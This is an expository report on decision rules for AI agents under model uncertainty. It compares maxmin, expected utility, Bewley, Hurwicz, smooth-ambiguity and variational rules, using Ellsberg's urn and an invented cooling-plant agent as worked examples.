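# Should advanced AI agents act on the worst model they find plausible?

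## Background: one probability distribution or a set of models

Maxmin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows it works out how well each action would do under every description of the world it finds plausible, then takes the action whose worst result is best. The usual alternative is expected utility maximisation, the rule of Bayesian decision theory, under which the agent gives each description a probability and takes the action with the best probability-weighted average result. Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics in the mid-twentieth century, and economists built it into a theory of choice in the 1980s. Some AI researchers have since taken it up because they want an advanced agent to stay careful in circumstances nobody foresaw.

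The two rules often agree. They come apart when an action does well under the likeliest description and very badly under an unlikely one.

### Models, policies and the maxmin formula

A *world model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of what the agent will observe and gain after each possible action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. Together, a policy and a world model assign a probability to every possible future. *Utility* is a number that measures how good a future is. The *expected utility* of policy π under model m, written V(π, m), is the average utility of these futures, weighted by their probabilities.

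Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define these terms exactly for a learning agent. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for a fixed γ below 1, and the whole sum multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. Their world models may depend on the whole history, not only the present state, because a complex environment hardly ever returns to exactly the same state.

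The agent begins with a *prior*, a set of weights w(m) that add up to 1 and express how strongly it believes each model. As evidence arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of that evidence under the model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again, which gives the *posterior*. Suppose an agent gives two models equal weight and then hears an alarm that had probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.3 under the second. The weights change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

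An expected-utility agent uses these weights directly. It chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ sum over all m of w(m) × V(π, m) ].

A maxmin agent works instead with an *uncertainty set* C, the set of models it treats as plausible, and chooses the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over m in C of V(π, m) ].

The second formula does not use the weights, though they may still help decide which models belong in C. Cohen and Hutter's agent adds models to the set in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share of the total. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic.

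Maxmin takes the minimum over models, not over outcomes, which makes it less extreme than it may sound. Within each model, the agent still averages over good and bad outcomes. If every model in C gives a coin an even chance of heads, a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 5 to a maxmin agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that the formula resembles a game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the most damaging model. But the agent need not believe that such an opponent exists.

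The members of C can also be probability distributions over models instead of single models. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent give the agent a list of statistical models and a set of priors over that list, and the agent judges each option by the worst prior. If the set contains every possible prior, the worst one puts all its weight on the worst model, which gives the formula above. The Bayesian rule is also a special case of maxmin, because an agent with only one prior in the set maximises expected utility. Most of the interesting sets lie between these extremes.

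### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, follows earlier economists in distinguishing three kinds of uncertainty. Under *risk*, the agent has a single, fully specified probability distribution but does not know which outcome will occur. Under *ambiguity*, it has a set of distributions and assumes that one of them is right but does not know which. Under *misspecification*, the true distribution is not in the set.

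A gambler betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn faces risk if he knows that half the balls are red. If he knows only that the balls are red and yellow, he faces ambiguity about the proportion. He faces misspecification if the urn also contains a green ball, or if the person drawing can see the colours, and he has not considered that possibility.

A maxmin agent is pessimistic about which model in its set is true (ambiguity) but takes no account of the chance that none of them is (misspecification). *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a more general rule, under which the agent also considers distributions outside its set but adds a penalty that grows with their distance from it. A distant distribution therefore affects the choice only if it is very damaging. If the penalty is infinite, no outside distribution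 affects the choice, and the rule becomes plain maxmin.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument against relying on a single distribution is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In the version used here, which swaps his colours and reduces the prize, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in a proportion the gambler does not know. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 10. If utility equals the payoff, each bet has a range of expected values, one for each possible number of red balls.

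| Bet | Winning balls | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 60 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Black or yellow | 30 to 90 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 60 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Most people bet on black rather than red, and on red-or-yellow rather than black-or-yellow. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. Maxmin gives the same answers, because the worst-case expected payoff is 3.33 for black and 0 for red, and 6.67 for red-or-yellow and 3.33 for black-or-yellow.

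No single probability distribution can produce both choices. If B, R and Y are the probabilities of the three colours, a gambler who maximises expected utility and prefers black to red must have B greater than R. If he also prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, then R + Y must be greater than B + Y. Subtracting Y from both sides gives R greater than B, which contradicts the first choice. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction, because the prize multiplies both sides equally. An expected-utility gambler who thinks red and yellow equally likely is indifferent within each pair.

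The choices also break the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Black and red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow are the same two bets, except that both pay 10 if the ball is yellow. So anyone who prefers black in the first pair should prefer black-or-yellow in the second. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if guided by one probability distribution and one utility function. If he is right about the axioms, the usual choices are a mistake.

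Ellsberg did not think so. His evidence at that stage was informal, mostly the answers of colleagues who had time to reflect. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms. Others broke them and declined to change their answers after thinking the matter over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Their persistence does not make the choices rational, but it counts against the idea that they had merely slipped. Nor were they looking only at the worst outcomes. All four bets can pay either 0 or 10, so someone who compared only worst outcomes would be indifferent between them. Ellsberg suggested that they were responding to the quality of their information about the odds, which he called ambiguity.

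### The Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem

Ellsberg had found a pattern of choice that expected utility rules out. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which axioms an agent must satisfy to behave like a maxmin agent.

Their framework has *states*, which are the possible facts of the matter, and *acts*, which assign a result to each state. A result may itself be a lottery with known odds, which lets them mix two acts. A half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's result and g's result in that state. In this setting, the *independence axiom* replaces the sure-thing principle. It requires that if an agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h.

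Mixing the bets on the urn with a bet on yellow shows why an agent that dislikes ambiguity will reject this. In the worst case, a bet on black is worth 3.33 and a bet on red is worth 0. An even mixture of black and yellow is worth 5 if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability at least one third, so its worst case is 1.67. An even mixture of red and yellow is worth 5 if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability exactly two thirds, so its worst case is 3.33. The order reverses because yellow hedges red but not black, since there are more yellow balls when there are fewer red ones.

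Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same result in every state. They call this *certainty-independence*. A constant act cannot hedge anything, so mixing it with other acts does not change their ranking. If black and red are each mixed evenly with a sure 4, for example, their worst cases become 3.67 and 2, in the same order as before.

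They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*: if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Red and yellow each have a worst case of 0, while their even mixture has a worst case of 3.33. Without this axiom, certainty-independence would also allow agents that seek out ambiguity. The other axioms are conventional. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. No act is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides the choice. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

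The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions over the states such that the agent ranks every act f by

min over P in C of [ expected value of u(f) under P ].

The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The set C is also unique, provided that the agent is not indifferent among all acts. C is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a finite list of models does not change a policy's worst-case expected utility, because the policy's expected utility under an average of two models is never below the lower of its values under the two.

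The proof first assigns each act a value, which is the utility of the sure result that the agent finds equally good. The axioms imply that adding a constant to an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and that doubling the utilities doubles the value. They also imply that the value of a sum of two acts is at least the sum of their values. For example, a bet paying 10 on red and a bet paying 10 on yellow are worth 0 each, but the two together are worth 6.67. By a standard result about separating convex sets, each act then has a distribution under which its expected utility equals its value and no other act's expected utility is below that other act's value. The set C consists of these distributions and their averages.

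The theorem establishes that an agent with such preferences acts as if it had the set C and feared the worst member, but not that C is what the agent believes. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, explain why the set reflects both the agent's information and its tastes. A person who bets on a coin as if heads had probability one half may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind his ignorance. His choices are the same either way, so they yield the same one-member set. Nehring (2016) notes more generally that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot arrive at anything beyond behaviour. One response, from Gajdos et al. (2008), is to include the agent's information in the theory as a separate object, so that the set the agent acts on depends on both that information and its attitude to imprecision.

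A common complaint is that maxmin is, in the words of Gilboa and Marinacci, "almost paranoid". This complaint is much stronger if the set C contains every model that the evidence leaves open. If C already reflects how much ambiguity the agent is prepared to tolerate, acting on its worst member need not be extreme.

Economists start from an agent's choices and derive the set of models, whereas the designer of an AI agent specifies the set and the choices follow from it. The axioms then describe the behavior the designer is committing to, and it is worth asking whether that behavior is acceptable. The axioms give no guidance on which models to include. An agent with a single, badly overconfident distribution satisfies all of them, and so does an agent that includes every possible distribution and judges each act by its outcome in the worst possible state.

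### The cooling example

This report uses an invented example throughout, in which an AI agent runs the cooling system of an industrial plant. The agent can switch to a new setting (New), keep the old one (Old) or ask an engineer to decide (Ask). It has three models of how the plant will respond. Under M1 the new setting works very well, under M2 it works fairly well, and under M3 it fails. The agent's posterior weights on M1, M2 and M3 are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

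| Action | M1 (0.80) | M2 (0.15) | M3 (0.05) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 70 | 0 | 90.5 | 0 |
| Old | 60 | 55 | 50 | 58.75 | 50 |
| Ask | 90 | 60 | 40 | 83 | 40 |

If the agent maximizes expected utility, it picks New, which has an expected utility of 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 0 = 90.5. If it applies maxmin over the three models, it picks Old, which never yields less than 50. By the agent's own weights, Old yields 31.75 less than New on average. Ask ranks second under both rules.

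The two rules also respond very differently to the weight on M3. Asking the engineer yields 10 less than New under M1 and M2, and 40 more under M3. An expected-utility agent would therefore switch from New to Ask only if the weight on M3 rose above 0.20, four times its present value. The maxmin agent ignores the weight once M3 is in the set, and would keep the old setting even if that weight were one in a million. If M3 were removed, the worst cases would be 70 for New, 55 for Old and 60 for Ask, so maxmin would also pick New.

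A set of priors is a compromise between a single probability distribution and a bare set of models. Suppose the designer is confident only that the weight on M3 is at most 0.10, and keeps the weights on M1 and M2 in their present ratio of 16 to 3. The worst-case expected utility is then 85.7 for New, 80.7 for Ask and 58.3 for Old, so maxmin chooses New, as expected utility does.

The designer's choice of action thus depends on the basis for the figure 0.05. It may summarise long experience with plants of this kind, or it may be left over from a prior that somebody picked for convenience. The designer needs to know whether the agent's evidence justifies one set of weights or only a range of them.

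## Deciding whether a single prior is enough

A Bayesian would say that one set of weights is always enough. Suppose the designer of the cooling agent cannot decide whether the weight on M3, the model under which the new setting fails, should be 0.05 or 0.25. The designer can give each figure an even chance and use the average, 0.15. This is below 0.20, the weight at which asking the engineer becomes better, so the agent picks New. Expected utility is linear in the weights, so only the average matters in a single decision. An agent that is sure of 0.15 will act the same as one that gives 0.05 and 0.25 even chances, though they will learn at different speeds.

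### The sure-thing principle, Dutch books and money pumps

Savage illustrated his sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The man would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains that the sure-thing principle also underpins Bayesian updating. To compare two actions in the event that an alarm sounds, an agent can imagine that both lead to the same result if the alarm stays silent, and ask which it prefers. Under the principle, the answer does not depend on what that shared result is. If an agent violates the principle, its best response to the alarm may depend on what it would have gained had there been no alarm.

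Other arguments for expected utility are based on what an opponent could take from an agent that departs from it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an agent that prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It trades A for C and C for B, then pays a small sum to get A back, so it ends up with what it started with and less money. Gustafsson finds arguments of this kind compelling for three of the axioms behind expected utility: completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity and independence.

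A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept but that together lose it money whatever happens. An agent that gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each would pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 on rain and another 6 for a bet that pays 10 on no rain, spending 12 to receive 10. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. They do not rule out maxmin, because every distribution in the agent's set can be coherent. A maxmin agent trades less when the odds are doubtful. It would pay nothing for Ellsberg's bet on red, and would want at least 6.67 to sell the same bet.

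Maxmin is more vulnerable when information arrives between trades. Suppose the agent holds a bet on Ellsberg's urn that pays 10 on black or yellow and is worth 3.33 in the worst case. It will pay 1 to exchange this for a bet on red or yellow, which is worth 6.67. Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent collects 10. If it is not, the agent updates every distribution in its set, and the probability of black now lies between one third and 1. In the worst case, a bet on red is now worth 0 and a bet on black is worth 3.33, so the agent pays another 1 to switch to black. The agent ends up with what its original bet would have paid, minus 1 if the ball is yellow and minus 2 otherwise.

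An agent that looked ahead would keep its original bet, and an agent that stuck to its plan would not switch to black. Gustafsson lists both replies among the standard objections to money pumps and argues against the second. Both also have drawbacks, since Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that ambiguity-averse agents who avoid such losses may let sunk costs influence them or turn down free information.

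### Whether a capable AI must maximise expected utility

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out an argument, based on work by the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. The first premise is that an agent that breaks any of the axioms of expected utility theory can be led through a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. The second is that advanced AI will not accept certain losses, because developers will work hard to make their systems competent and competent systems do not accept them. The argument concludes that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms. Bales rejects both premises.

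The claim about trades does not hold for the axiom of continuity. This axiom requires, among other things, that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller figure. Paying the penny does not guarantee a loss, though it may look foolish.

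Maxmin gains little from this gap, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include continuity. Its defenders have a stronger point in that Bales assumes the agent has a single prior and treats every option as a known distribution over outcomes. When the odds are known, a maxmin agent satisfies all the axioms, including independence. An opponent can exploit it only with trades whose odds are unknown, like those on the urn.

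Bales's doubts about the second premise apply to those trades too. A flaw in an agent's preferences harms it only if somebody knows about the flaw, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. Such a person could also exploit an expected-utility maximiser by lying, making threats or using better information. Coherence takes effort that developers could spend elsewhere, and calculating expected utility exactly is intractable for an agent that distinguishes very finely between states of the world. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences, yet they survive in ruthless competition.

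Bales is left with the weaker claim that development will push AI towards maximising expected utility, most strongly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Even this claim may be uninformative, since any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. Although Bales is predicting what AI will be like, the same reasoning applies to how we should design it. An agent that trades all day with strangers has a much stronger reason to be coherent than the cooling agent, which nobody is offering bets.

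### Reasons for keeping a set, and the Bayesian replies

The evidence may not support any particular weights. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, all you know about a factory is that it makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is no longer than one half is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. What you know about the factory gives you no reason to prefer one of these assumptions over the others. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who defend the Bayesian approach, grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

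Bayesians reply that the agent must act anyway, and that the ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single figure. Soares adds in *Knightian uncertainty* (another name for ambiguity) that a wide range can make an agent helpless. He imagines a tennis match that is already over, so the right probability that a given player won is either 0 or 1. A maxmin agent whose set contains both possibilities will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour.

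A narrower range can still leave the decision open, as the range from 0.05 to 0.25 does for the cooling agent. A Bayesian can check how sensitive the choice is to the prior and look for more evidence. If the true hypothesis has any positive weight in the prior, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows, by a theorem that Gelb (2025) attributes to Blackwell and Dubins in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. The theorem doesn't cover policies the agent does not follow, so an agent that always keeps the old setting may never find out how the new one performs.

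Gelb's main objection is that the true hypothesis often has no weight. Suppose an agent believes it is watching independent flips of a coin with a fixed bias, and starts out thinking all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles near one half, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose they come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before a run of eight tails. At the start of every later run, it again gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't come up in that run.

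An AI system in the real world should expect to be in this position, because it is part of the world it is trying to predict and cannot contain a complete model of something more complex than itself. The same difficulty arises when it models its own future versions, or other agents that are modelling it. Gelb wants to replace Bayesianism with infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent judges the hypothesis by the worst distribution in the set.

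A Bayesian can add a hypothesis about doubling runs, but only after thinking of it. One reader of Gelb's essay raised a subtler objection: a learner may be able to identify a hypothesis that it cannot compute. For example, an unknown function might take a network and return the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a single query on a fully connected network of n points settles which function it is, because the first returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to specify a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. This seems right, but it does not by itself favour sets over a single prior. A set of coin biases would fail on the doubling runs as badly as a prior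 over them. A set helps if it is loose enough to allow, for example, any behaviour from some part of the environment.

In Gelb's other example, a predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each question has an even chance of either answer. A player who bets on an answer wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right and expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would answer both questions correctly, which has probability 1/4, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of models that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Her worst case is negative for any bet and zero for refusing, so she refuses.

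According to Gelb, Bob can escape only by accepting an odd causal structure, in which his answers seem to make themselves wrong. A Bayesian may find this less odd, since it amounts to suspecting that Omega is good at predicting him. Bob should stop betting once he thinks the probability of this is above about 0.095. If he starts at 0.01, six straight losses will raise it past that point. He could also gain his 5 cents by answering with the toss of a coin that Omega cannot predict. Bob gets into trouble because he rules out prediction, but the example shows how costly such an omission can be.

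Soares also replies more generally that caution belongs in the utilities. If a cooling failure would be a disaster, the designer should not score it as 0. An expected-utility agent that gives M3 a weight of 0.05 asks the engineer instead of choosing the new setting once the utility of failure falls below −150. Maxmin does not guarantee caution either. In one of Soares's games, a player faces one of two boxes and does not know which. Drawer A holds a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 99 per cent but has a slightly positive expected value, $3 in one box and $5 in the other. Drawer B pays a guaranteed $2 or $10, depending on the box. If utility equals money, maxmin selects drawer A, because its worst expected value is $3 and drawer B's is $2.

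This is a good argument against using maxmin instead of measuring how bad an outcome is, but it does not remove the need for a weight. If the weight on M3 were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the agent would ask the engineer only if the utility of failure were below −950.

### The least-favourable prior

The two sides are closer than they look, because a maxmin choice is usually also a Bayesian choice for some prior. Let W be the set of priors the agent allows, and let V(π, w) be the expected utility of policy π when the models have weights w. Under the usual minimax conditions,

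max over π of [ min over w in W of V(π, w) ] = min over w in W of [ max over π of V(π, w) ].

On the left, the agent chooses a policy and then faces the worst prior for it. On the right, the agent knows the prior and chooses the best policy for it, but the prior is the *least-favourable prior*, the one whose best policy earns the least. Call the common value of the two sides v. The maxmin policy earns at least v under every prior in W, including the least-favourable one, and no policy earns more than v under that prior. So the maxmin policy is the best available to a Bayesian who holds that prior.

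The equation holds if, for example, there are finitely many models and policies, W is closed and convex, and the agent may randomise. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for agents that learn by acting in an unknown environment, with finitely many possible environments and a fixed number of steps. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) extends the result to a wide range of loss functions and shows that the worst distribution depends on which loss function the agent uses.

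In the cooling example, if every set of weights is allowed, the least-favourable prior puts all its weight on M3. Under that prior, the best action is Old, with a utility of 50, and Old would be worth more under any other prior. The maxmin agent therefore acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the new setting will fail. When judging a cautious system, a reviewer may find it useful to work out the prior it is acting on and ask whether anyone could take that prior seriously.

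The least-favourable prior depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent can also shut the plant down, with utilities of 30, 35 and 70 under M1, M2 and M3. The least-favourable prior now gives M2 and M3 a weight of one half each. Under this prior, Old and shutting down both have an expected utility of 52.5, compared with 50 for Ask and 35 for New. The agent's best policy is to keep the old setting with probability 7/8 and shut down with probability 1/8, which guarantees an expected utility of at least 52.5 under every model. The prior alone does not determine these probabilities, because a Bayesian who held it would be indifferent between the two actions.

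Randomising can also improve a maxmin agent's worst case. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, describe one urn with 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another with 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A maxmin agent can bet on white from the known urn or on either colour from the unknown urn. It chooses the known urn, where it has a 49 per cent chance of winning. No single prior supports this choice, because at least one colour in the unknown urn must have a probability of 50 per cent or more. As Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961, the agent could do better by its own standard if it tossed a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, because it would then win with probability 50 per cent whatever the mixture. Tossing a coin would also let Soares's tennis gambler accept the bookmaker's odds.

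With finitely many states, any choice that is not optimal under any prior is worse in every state than some randomised choice. In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes that even someone who follows Wald's worst-case rule always chooses as if maximising expected utility.

So when an agent can randomise, a single decision cannot show that it lacks a prior. Bayesian and maxmin agents differ when the same agent faces different sets of options. Only evidence changes a Bayesian's prior. Adding a shutdown button provides no evidence about how the plant responds to a new setting, so the Bayesian's prior on that question stays the same, but the maxmin agent's least-favourable prior moves from certainty in M3 to an even split. Similarly, with Ellsberg's urn, some prior justifies each of the usual choices, but no single prior justifies both. A defender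 of maxmin can reply that the least-favourable prior is a by-product of finding a policy that does tolerably well under every prior in W, not a belief.

There is some evidence for using minimax policies, which Kleine Buening and colleagues found more robust in their experiments than policies designed for a uniform prior. They also warn against leaving W unrestricted, since the worst prior might then be one under which every reward is zero and all policies are equally bad. To avoid this, they measure how far a policy's utility falls short of the best possible policy's, rather than the utility itself.

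### A test for manipulable odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a sound habit. Someone who offers you a bet or a used car often knows more than you do and may be able to change the odds, so it makes sense to assume the worst. On their account, people carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody is manipulating the urn. As evidence, Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite experiments by Yoram Halevy, who also tested whether his subjects could work out the overall odds of a two-stage lottery by multiplying probabilities. Among those who could, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of those who could not were averse to it. This correlation is consistent with a mistake, but it cannot show that Ellsberg's more reflective subjects were making one. Siniscalchi objects that when Al-Najjar and Weinstein call the consequences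 of ambiguity aversion absurd, they are expressing their own preferences, not a rule of rationality.

Whatever explains Ellsberg's choices, a designer can draw a practical test from this argument. For each uncertain quantity, the designer can ask whether anyone who might gain from the agent's mistakes knows the odds better than the agent does, or can change them in response to what it does. If so, as is clearly the case with Omega, the designer should plan for the worst that party could do. Otherwise, the designer can use the best available weights, even if they are rough. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite similar advice from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who tells investors facing unclear odds to compare their knowledge with the other party's.

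The cooling plant cannot exploit badly chosen weights, so the test favours using the weights. The answer might change if the 0.05 came from a company that sells the new setting, or if an intruder could alter the sensor readings. The designer could then widen the range for the affected quantities only. The designer can use the test to check whether somebody might exploit badly chosen weights, but it does not make the weights any less arbitrary.

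### Accepting a set without accepting maxmin

A designer who decides that no single prior is defensible still has to choose a rule. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein accepts that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities, perhaps including on questions about AI. But he treats eliminating the worst case as a temptation rather than the obvious response.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed one alternative. As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) describes it, the agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. If neither option does, the agent does not rank them. An agent that follows this rule violates completeness, which Gustafsson also defends with a money-pump argument, but it does not have to be pessimistic.

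Suppose the designer of the cooling agent is confident only that the weight on M3 is at most 0.30, and keeps the weights on M1 and M2 in their ratio of 16 to 3. New and Ask both have higher expected utility than Old for every weight in this range, so Bewley's rule excludes Old. New beats Ask if the weight on M3 is below 0.20 and loses to it above that, so the rule does not rank them, and the designer needs some further reason to choose between them. Maxmin would choose Ask, because its worst-case expected utility is 71.7, compared with 66.7 for New.

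## Choosing a decision rule

In the cooling example, expected utility and maxmin both rank Ask, the option of asking the engineer, second. Several other rules choose it. Some of these rules use the weights on the models, while others need only the list of models, and nearly all violate a condition that expected utility or maxmin satisfies. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) was an early study of such rules through their axioms, and economists still compare them that way.

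### The Hurwicz rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for cases where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. The designer sets a number a between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the policy π with the highest

a × [ min over m of V(π, m) ] + (1 − a) × [ max over m of V(π, m) ].

If a is 1, this is maxmin. In the cooling example the scores are 100 − 100a for New, 90 − 50a for Ask and 60 − 10a for Old. The agent therefore picks New if a is below 0.2, Ask if a is between 0.2 and 0.75, and Old if a is above 0.75.

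The rule lets a designer be less than fully pessimistic without stating any probabilities. However, it violates uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. Suppose one option pays 10 only under M1, another pays 10 only under M2, and both pay nothing under M3. Each option scores 10(1 − a). An even mixture pays 5 under M1 and M2 and nothing under M3, so it scores only 5(1 − a).

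A bigger problem is that models between the best and the worst have no influence. New gets the same score whether it yields 1 or 70 under M2. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why this is hard to avoid without weighting the models. Suppose it doesn't matter which model produces which utility, or whether we merge two models when each option yields the same utility under both. One option yields (0, 0, 100) under three models, and another yields (100, 100, 0). If we merge the first two models, the options become (0, 100) and (100, 0), which are equally good. Reordering the second option's original utilities gives (0, 100, 100). So (0, 0, 100) is as good as (0, 100, 100), and any option (0, x, 100) with x between 0 and 100 is as good as either.

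Yet (0, 100, 100) is better than (0, 0, 100) under one model and worse under none. Anyone who therefore prefers (0, 100, 100) has to drop one of the assumptions. The cooling agent gives M1 a weight of 0.80 and M3 a weight of 0.05, so it has good reason to drop the first assumption.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) attributes a later version to Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. This version mixes the lowest and highest expected utility over a set of priors. Every prior averages over all the models, so the middle models count again. If the weight on M3 can be anything from 0 to 0.30, and the weights on M1 and M2 keep their usual ratio of 16 to 3, this rule picks New when a is up to two thirds and Ask when a is higher.

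### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep the weights and average twice. The agent first works out its expected utility under each model, then applies an increasing function φ to each result and averages again. It chooses the policy with the highest

sum over m of w(m) × φ(V(π, m)).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as utility rises, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies from model to model. In Ellsberg's urn, if a gambler's weights treat red and yellow alike, bets on black and red have the same average value. But the value of the bet on red depends on the mixture of red and yellow, so a gambler with a concave φ values it less than the bet on black.

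The main attraction is that the formula separates beliefs from tastes, which maxmin's set of priors combines. The weights represent what the agent believes, and φ represents its attitude to being unsure. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager whose experts give different probabilities that a venture will succeed. He may think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, yet treat this guess more cautiously than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery.

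The first two axioms require the agent to maximize expected utility, one for gambles with known odds and the other for bets on which model is right. A third axiom links them by treating any option as a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount the option would be worth if that model were right. The agent can then violate the sure-thing principle, but only where it is unsure of the probabilities.

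Critics object that a bet on which model is right may never be settled. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that an observable event can often stand in for the model, such as a particular expert turning out to be the best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid such bets by deriving the rule from preferences over ordinary options. They study the case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true model.

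A convenient choice is φ(v) = −exp(−v/θ), where a smaller θ means more caution. Adding the same amount to every utility then leaves the agent's choices as they were. To express the result in units of utility, we can calculate the sure utility that the agent finds equally good:

−θ × log [ sum over m of w(m) × exp(−V(π, m)/θ) ].

With θ = 20, this is 56.3 for New, 58.6 for Old and 75.3 for Ask, so the agent picks Ask. It would pick New if θ were above about 45 and Old if θ were below about 6.3. As *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes, the rule becomes maxmin as θ approaches zero.

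### Variational and multiplier preferences

As Formenti puts it, maxmin treats every prior in the set equally and excludes all others outright. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace this sharp boundary with a penalty c(p) on each set of weights p. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

min over p of [ sum over m of p(m) × V(π, m) + c(p) ].

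Maxmin is the case in which the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. In the *multiplier* rule, which Hansen and Sargent developed for macroeconomics, the agent has a best guess w and the penalty is θ × R(p‖w). R(p‖w) is the relative entropy, which measures how far p is from w and is the sum over m of p(m) × log[p(m)/w(m)].

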